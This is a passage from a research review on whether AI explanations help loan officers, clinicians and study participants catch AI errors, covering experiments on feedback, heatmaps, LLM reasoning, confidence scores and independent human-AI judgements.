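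They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had given participants feedback on outcomes. A typical experiment consisted of one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Among results with explanations, synergy depended strongly on feedback:

| What participants received | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
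| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The loss without feedback is fairly certain, but the gain with feedback is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations, which fits the idea that people need to see outcomes to learn how useful an explanation is. The results kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the experiments, one at a time.

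No experiment in the ten papers varied feedback, so the comparison is correlational. The 24 positive results also come from only four papers, including Bansal et al. (2021) and Alufaisan et al. (2021). In both, explanations gave no benefit beyond that of the AI's prediction alone. People in such experiments may have worked well with the AI, but not because of the explanations.

The GPT-4o experiment by Marusich and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the idea. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, but explanations still did not make them more accurate. Twenty test cases may have been too few to learn from, or GPT-4o's explanations may have contained no clues to when it was wrong. To settle the question, researchers need an experiment that gives feedback to only some participants, both with and without explanations.

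Loan officers are poorly placed to learn from feedback. A default may take a year or more to appear, long after the officer has forgotten the explanation, and refusals produce no feedback. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. A lender could instead train officers on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, though most of these would be applications it had accepted.

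### Whether participants could have found the right answer

A more basic objection applies to many of the experiments in which researchers blame people for relying too much on AI. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that participants often lack the information to identify the correct response. As Berger and colleagues summarise the criticism, even a perfectly rational person could not have identified it, and some of the experiments in the 2024 analysis have this flaw.

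For example, an experiment might show volunteers a borrower's income, debt and late payments, along with a model's prediction that the borrower will default. The volunteers do not know how accurate the model is, how many borrowers default, or how strongly each feature is related to default. The model has already used every fact they can see. If the borrower repaid, the volunteers would have had no basis for rejecting the prediction.

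In that situation, the best strategy may be to follow the model every time. The agreement rate would then be 100% and the recovery rate 0%. A researcher who looked only at recovery would report severe overreliance, even though people had made the best possible use of what they knew.

The objection applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. Someone who thinks hard enough can solve a logic question or a visual puzzle without knowing anything about the AI, so failing to correct a wrong answer on these tasks is a real failure. The objection is stronger when the task is to predict whether a student will pass a course from a dozen facts, although feedback gave Marusich and colleagues' participants some idea of GPT-4o's accuracy. In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators could read the full proposals, but whether a proposal deserved to advance was partly a matter of opinion.

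### A trial with checkable errors

A lender can test its officers on files that contain an error they are able to find. It could take real applications, add a false late payment to some, and include a bank statement showing that the customer paid on time. The model would recommend refusal because of the false entry, but an officer who checked the statement would see that the recommendation was wrong. The remaining files should be accurate and give no reason to override the model.

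The lender would randomly assign its officers to the three groups and give them the same files and the same amount of time. It should tell them how accurate the model usually is and what each kind of mistake costs. Because the trial would contain more errors than normal work, the lender should measure agreement and recovery in the trial and use them in the formula with the model's usual error rate, rather than report the raw accuracy.

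The trial also needs enough wrong predictions to give a clear result. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 20% to 30%, each group would need to give about 290 answers on files with wrong predictions, or more if some officers are consistently more careful than others. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, each group gave 80 such answers. If each officer reviewed ten of these files, the lender would need at least 29 officers per group. Smaller lenders would therefore have to run the trial together or ask the supplier to run it across several customers.

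## What explanations do for clinicians

Most participants in the experiments on decisions were students or online volunteers, who had little specialist knowledge to check an AI's reasons against. Doctors have that knowledge, so a radiologist who reads in an AI's explanation that a scan shows a fluid-filled cyst can check the scan for one. If explanations help anyone catch an AI's mistakes, they should help professionals working in their own field.

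### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In late 2025, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 US radiologists for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist reviewed about 20 patient cases, with one or two CT or MRI images per case, and typed a diagnosis for each. One group worked alone. The other three had help from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. One of these groups got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third got a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

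| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

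The rates are given as ranges because they differed depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, following GPT-4 means giving the first diagnosis listed.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures offer little support for this.

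Some of the gain came from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. Radiologists in that group followed more than 90% of correct diagnoses, so one more correct case could have added between four and five points if nobody would otherwise have solved it. The researchers also compared the groups only on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. Scores that high suggest GPT-4 was right on nearly all of these cases, so the comparison cannot show much about whether radiologists catch its errors. The reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct (P = 0.016), so some of the benefit may have come from the reasoning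 itself.

If so, it probably came from radiologists accepting more correct diagnoses. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25% to 31%), and only the list did clearly worse.

The radiologists do not seem to have relied much on GPT-4's reasoning to judge its diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases where the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of cases where the reasoning contained errors. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, the errors should have made them more doubtful.

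### Named features and heatmaps

Dermatologists gained less, in a study that used a different kind of explanation. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. The AI, an image classifier, was trained on images that dermatologists had annotated with the features they use themselves, so it could name the features behind a prediction and mark where they were.

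The dermatologists first saw each photograph with the AI's prediction, and later with both the prediction and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles they got right, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). On 16 photographs, that is less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

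The dermatologists all saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the same photographs again. The study had no comparison group that saw the bare prediction twice, which would have measured this effect. The 2.8 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the explanations added, unless tiredness or boredom worsened the dermatologists' performance the second time.

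A similar experiment found no clear benefit from heatmaps. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons, like the dermatologists, had the advantage of another look. When a heatmap led them to change their answer, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

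The neurosurgeons ended up about as accurate as the AI, an image model that Jin and colleagues report was 88.0% accurate. If they had been combining their own knowledge with the model's output, they might have been more accurate than it was.

The kind of explanation may account for the different results. A heatmap shows a neurosurgeon where the model found something, which is usually the tumour the neurosurgeon was already looking at. An explanation that names a feature and marks its location gives a dermatologist a claim to check. But the two experiments also differed in specialty, task and AI, so they cannot show whether the kind of explanation made the difference.

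### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

Explanations can also be wrong when the advice is sound. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The AI's explanations use a variant of the Shapley value that also gives credit to pairs of features, such as a recent dose and the blood glucose that followed it.

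Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. The researchers measured how far each choice was from a dose agreed by three specialists:

| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations significantly raised clinicians' confidence compared with having no help, but did not significantly change their accuracy compared with the dose alone. Most of the overall improvement was among the four junior clinicians.

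For ten cases, the researchers then made the explanations faulty by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the juniors. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the fall may reflect clinicians who sensibly became less confident. The result suggests that bad explanations can spoil good advice, but the study had too few people and cases to measure how often they do.

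The correct explanations are also problematic because, after specialists reviewed early versions, the researchers added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation presented this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense, while the constrained version presented it as a reason to raise the dose.

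The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the new explanation hid a fault that a doctor needed to know about. The same treatment could have made an explanation of the pneumonia model show asthma as a danger while the model still treated it as protective. The share of explanation items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but this measures how plausible the explanations are, not whether they are faithful to the model.

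### Whether explanations expose a biased model

The best-known test of explanations as a safeguard ran from April 2022 to January 2023, before language models were common in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes for each patient. The Hospitalist reports that they were right 73% of the time without AI. They then judged six patients with help from image models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased.

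Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heatmaps accompanied the predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the smaller loss could be due to chance. Some heatmaps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

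To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, suspect that the model was reacting to age, and then disregard its prediction. The heatmap helped only with the first step. Ghassemi and her colleagues had predicted something similar, that doctors would decide for themselves what a highlighted area meant.

Other experiments with clinicians had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so poor output from an explanation method cannot account for the result. In an eye-tracking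 experiment, doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

Explanations may still make doctors less confident in a wrong answer. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), Sümer, Huber and colleagues asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists answered first on their own and then again after seeing an image classifier's predictions, a third of which were wrong. Some also saw explanations, in the form of heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had affected each prediction.

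| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence when the AI was wrong (five-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong predictions did about the same harm with or without an explanation, although confidence fell a little more when the prediction came with an explanation. In a clinic, a less confident geneticist might order a genetic test before telling the family anything. An experiment that records only the diagnosis would not measure that benefit.

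Newer language models give more convincing reasons for their suggestions, which helps clinicians when the suggestions are right but misleads them when they are wrong. In an experiment from August 2026, Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales were associated with 0.79 times the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion and 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong one. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, multiplying the odds by 1.71 would raise that to about 42%.

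For one patient with a rare tumour of the lining of the lung, the language model suggested a different tumour. Its rationale was persuasive, scoring 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Experts had 0.54 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, so if non-experts accepted 30% of them, experts would accept about 19%. Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so easier or more deceptive cases may account for part of the pattern.

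### Which types of explanation have support

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The studies appeared between 2019 and 2025, and their support for each type of explanation looks like this:

| Type | Studies | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps and other feature attributions | 37 | Clinicians often rate them as clear and trustworthy | The better-designed experiments mostly found no gain in accuracy |
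| Examples, including similar cases and counterfactuals | 11 | In one study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% | The strongest study tested people who were not medical experts |
| Named concepts | 6 | In six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations of pregnancy scans useful in about three quarters of cases | That study measured usefulness ratings and not better diagnoses |

The evidence for examples and concepts is promising but limited. The strongest study of examples randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. People preferred the counterfactuals and trusted them more, but this does not show that a radiologist would make fewer mistakes with them.

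Studies of prostate scans allow a rare comparison of different kinds of explanation within one specialty. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and in a companion study such maps did not help radiologists detect tumours. In a third study, seven radiologists scored tumours more accurately when they used explanations based on named concepts. The studies were small and differed in design, but the contrast fits the results from the dermatologists and neurosurgeons.

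Of the 34 studies in the review that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, but some of these effects came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. The count includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, and the heatmap contributed less than one percentage point of that rise.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. About two thirds of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong, and two of those found that explanations helped. In another, clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions even on cases it had misclassified. A study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer found that adding detail to the explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

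Only four studies tested explanations in live or nearly live clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In another, doctors at three centres became better at grading narrowed arteries in the neck. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better, and none followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the AI.

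### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, including those who saw its reasoning. The gap is larger with newer systems. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares doctors with MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis.

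On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% correctly and generalist physicians diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could look things up but worked alone. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the first set, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that neither took part. Most of the advantage came from the underlying language models. With only a short prompt, GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases correctly.

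A doctor's judgement can add less to an AI this accurate. If the AI is right 83% of the time and a doctor rejects one in ten of its correct diagnoses, then by the agreement and recovery formula the doctor must correct about half of its wrong ones to match its accuracy. Generalists who solve 36% of such cases unaided are unlikely to do that by reading the AI's reasons, because a doctor who would have missed a diagnosis will also find it hard to judge an argument for it.

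When an AI is more accurate than the doctors using it, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often could raise accuracy even if it gives them no insight. That would count as a success in an experiment, but a hospital could get the same result by telling doctors how accurate the AI is, or by letting it make the diagnosis. A hospital that relied on such explanations would also lose the protection people expect from a doctor's review, since doctors would be approving diagnoses without being able to tell when one was wrong.

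Spitzer and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that lists of possible diagnoses might suit more accurate AI. They presumably suggest this because overreliance does less harm when mistakes are rare. But when GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw a list followed its first diagnosis less often than the other groups followed the diagnosis they were shown, so the list would make radiologists less accurate even with an AI that never made a mistake.

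Explanations are more likely to help doctors check the facts the AI started from than to help them check its reasoning. A doctor may be unable to say whether a rare diagnosis follows from a set of findings, but can see whether the patient has the rash in the notes or whether the scan belongs to the right person. The result depends heavily on these facts. In Song and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was right on 76% of cases when radiologists described the images for it, while GPT-4o was right on 27% when it had to read the images itself. The difference between the models explains some of that gap, but GPT-5 also relied on the radiologists' descriptions. An explanation that lists the findings behind a diagnosis, and a test that would confirm it, gives the doctor something to verify without having to reason better than the AI.

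Such checks matter more with real patients than in simulations, where the case file is complete and correct. Microsoft plans to assess MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will use it alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The comparison will show how often the two differ, but not whether explanations help the doctors tell which is right.

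## Designing AI support so that people catch errors

GPT-5's written reasons helped students accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones on logic questions, but written explanations did little for visual puzzles. There are two accounts of what determines whether an explanation helps: whether people can use it to check the answer, and whether checking is worth the effort.

### Whether people can check the answer

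*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's clearest example, the AI's answer is that a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and its explanation is a drawing of that path. Finding a path through a large maze is slow, but anyone can trace a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze.

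The same kind of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. Suppose an AI answers questions about a text and highlights the passage it relied on. If someone asks when a treaty was signed and the text is a trusted encyclopedia, the passage shows whether the answer is right. If the AI says a film review is positive, the highlighted words show what influenced it, but the review as a whole may still be negative.

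Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, explanations produced synergy, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. All five let people verify the answer. In three others, people with explanations also achieved synergy, but showing the AI's answer and confidence was enough to produce it. Most of the remaining tasks used feature attributions, which describe how a model reached its prediction but rarely show whether the prediction is right. A model can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, or right for a bad reason, in which case someone who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer.

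Even a weak AI can be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but a person can always tell when it is right. Someone who labels 50% of images correctly without help would accept the AI's correct labels and label the remaining images themselves, raising their accuracy to 55% (10% + 90% × 50%).

They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If an AI guesses the exit of a maze and then draws a valid path to it, the path misrepresents how the AI found the exit but still proves that the exit is right. The weights of a large linear model, by contrast, describe the model exactly, but nobody can use them to check its answer.

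This approach is hard to apply to lending, because no explanation can show which of two borrowers with identical applications will default. Fok and Weld therefore suggest judging a loan officer's reliance on the AI by the officer's strategy. Following the AI is appropriate if it is more likely than the officer to be right on the information available, even if it turns out to be wrong.

A loan officer can check a recorded late payment if the explanation links to the bank statement for that month. If the entry is false, the prediction rests on a mistake, but the applicant may still fail to repay. Similarly, a proposed path through a maze is invalid if it crosses a wall, but another path may exist.

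An explanation may also need to cover the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, though it fits the logic experiment, in which GPT-5's comments covered every answer option.

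### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of a correct answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to use and the reward for being right is high. The researchers also predicted that people would value explanations more when tasks were harder and when the explanations were easier to use.

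They tested these five predictions on 731 people and used some people's results in more than one study. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; answer alone or with a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones |
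| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's mistakes were | Overreliance fell to zero when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for medium mazes than small ones, and more for highlighted paths than written directions |

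The results support every prediction except the one that explanations would already help in medium mazes. In the third study, overreliance was zero when errors were very obvious, but this result came from only 15 people, so such errors may not always eliminate overreliance.

The account implies that people may check a more accurate AI less, because they gain less from each check. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, even a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents per maze. If the AI is wrong on one maze in 20, the check is worth at most 2.5 cents but takes just as long. Checking less is then sensible, as long as the AI's rare mistakes are no more serious than other mistakes.

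On Fok and Weld's account, paying people more would not help them catch errors with a list of feature weights, because the list gives them nothing to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies that people would not read even a perfect proof if reading it took as long as solving the problem. Designers therefore need explanations that people can check quickly.

Much of the evidence concerns explanations that don't let people check whether a model's answer is right. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula could check its arithmetic but not whether the price was right. Heatmaps on medical scans show which areas influenced the model's diagnosis, but they don't show whether it is correct.

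Other results fit the theory less well. Written reasons for law-school questions brought no gain in Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest those reasons were too complicated. That may be true, but if researchers decide whether an explanation was easy to check only after seeing the results, no result can count against the theory. Researchers could avoid this by first timing how long a separate group takes to check each explanation. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the radiologists who gained from GPT-4's reasoning followed correct diagnoses just as often when that reasoning contained errors.

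Checking was also unusually easy in the maze studies, because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path. When a language model is wrong about a loan applicant, the reasons it gives may contain no obvious error.

### Whether people look at explanations

An explanation that is quick to check still fails if people avoid it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided who should receive real $10,000 loans. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants. In each pair of unemployed borrowers, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%.

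*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants in a lending experiment chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants who earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for unfairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with a fixed bonus. This difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

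When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or not white, participants who read it were more likely to override the recommendation. Chan interprets avoiding the explanations as wilful ignorance, since it let people follow profitable advice without confronting how the AI had reached it. If a lender pays its officers by repayment and makes explanations optional, they may therefore skip the explanations that would reveal discrimination.

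In a second experiment, people also missed the practical value of explanations. An AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because it could show that the AI's rating rested on a misunderstanding, but participants offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when they were guided through this reasoning.

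Showing everyone explanations does not solve the problem either. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied 752 people in a task where they could have relevant information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them trust the AI more, agree with it more often, and rely less on their own knowledge.

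These results favour a specific prompt over a general explanation. For example, a lender's system could display "The employment gap added 15 points to this risk. Do you know the reason for it?" The officer would then know which outside knowledge would matter, but neither experiment tested such a prompt.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) proposes that people seek information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. The paper offers no new data, but it suggests why long explanations at every step of a task can backfire. Most of these explanations will not change what the person does next, so the person learns to skip them all.

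### Answering before seeing the AI

People who see an AI's answer first may never form their own view. Designers can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three: answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, and clicking a button to ask for it.

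In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. The forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. This result combines the three designs, so it does not show how much answering first reduced overreliance.

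The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked. They mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, so a lender might see little change among the officers who check least. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed the AI less when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that the forcing functions did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations.

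*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) suggests why answering first has this drawback. It reanalysed experiments in which people chose between two options. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They seem to become attached to an answer once they have given it, which helps them reject bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice.

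### Showing when the AI is unsure

People can use confidence scores to decide which predictions to examine, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with an AUC, here the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence scores don't help people distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

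An AI's confidence can be calibrated, matching its accuracy on average, without being sensitive. For example, an AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but people cannot use its score to decide which answers to doubt.

Li and Steyvers asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a moving display of dots. Participants answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, and could then change their own answers. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds.

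| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate, but people did significantly better with it than with any of the first three. An ideal user would accept its answers when it was confident, which would cover the 55% it got right, and rely on their own judgement for the rest. If they got 57% of the rest right, their overall accuracy would be 55% + 45% × 57%, or about 81%, close to the 78% that people achieved.

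This works only if people have some skill of their own. Someone who is guessing should follow the AI however confident it is, so the more accurate AI would be better for them. The participants also had 100 chances to learn what the scores meant, while loan officers get little feedback.

The main difficulty is getting an AI whose confidence is this informative. Li and Steyvers found that sensitivity varied widely among older open language models and was not always higher in the more accurate ones. GPT-5's probabilities were a poor guide in the logic experiment. A lender can measure sensitivity on past cases before deciding whether to display confidence.

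It could also use confidence to decide when to give advice. Kornowicz cites a 2023 experiment in which participants saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right, but still saw the explanation when the recommendation was withheld. This reduced overreliance.

### Evidence for and against each option

Another approach removes the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed evaluative AI, which may narrow down the options but lets the decision-maker choose which ones to explore and ask for the evidence for and against each. A loan officer might see that a steady income supports repayment and that high debt counts against it. Because the system gives no verdict, the officer has to weigh this evidence.

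Two tests gave opposite results. In one, reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people classified house prices as low, medium or high. They were more accurate and less likely to over-rely on the AI when it gave evidence for each option than when it gave a recommendation with an explanation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice.

Kornowicz asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. A logistic regression made the predictions, and SHAP sorted the facts into evidence for and against. One group worked alone, one saw the recommendation, one saw the evidence, one saw both, and one could open the evidence by clicking buttons. The last group's setup was the closest to evaluative AI, but its estimates were not significantly better, and participants made little use of the evidence.

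The experiments' designs may explain the difference. The house-price experiment displayed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz hid all of it behind buttons, as the original proposal recommends. His participants also had 20 facts to consider instead of six, so weighing the evidence took more effort. In both experiments, the evidence consisted of a model's assessment of each feature. A loan officer who reads that high debt counts against an applicant can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay, whichever column it appears in.

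### Collecting separate judgements

In all these designs, one person has to decide whether to believe the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers simulated this process using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In all ten datasets, the process was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

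They also compared separate judgements with 16 conditions from experiments on explainable AI. The separate judgements were more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three less accurate results all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own. Four of the 16 conditions did not involve explained advice. Three of these showed explanations without a prediction, and one showed a prediction with the AI's accuracy but no explanation.

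The advantage comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, about a third of the total. In 100 typical cases, the average results work out roughly as follows:

| Disagreement | Cases | Right if the first person sees the AI's advice | Right if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |

A second person has no earlier answer to defend, so they agree with the AI more often when it is correct. But people tend to find the same cases difficult, so the second person also makes many of the same mistakes as the AI. When the AI was wrong, separate judgements were about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice. The method produces more correct decisions overall but lets more of the AI's errors through, which makes it a poor choice if those errors are much more harmful than the ones people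 make.

If the two people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent, the method is a majority vote. With h as the people's accuracy and p as the AI's,

accuracy = hp + h²(1 − p) + h(1 − h)p

If officers are right 65% of the time and a model is right 78% of the time, having a second officer decide the files on which the first officer and the model disagree would make 77.7% of decisions right. About 42% of files would need a second officer. The hypothetical officers who saw the same model's predictions were right 74% of the time, or 75% when they also saw explanations.

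The method beats the AI alone only if (h / (1 − h))² is greater than p / (1 − p), where h is the accuracy of people and p is the accuracy of the AI. People must be right more than 75% of the time to improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, and more than about 81% of the time for an AI that is right 95% of the time. They need to be more accurate than this in practice, because people and AI often fail on the same cases.

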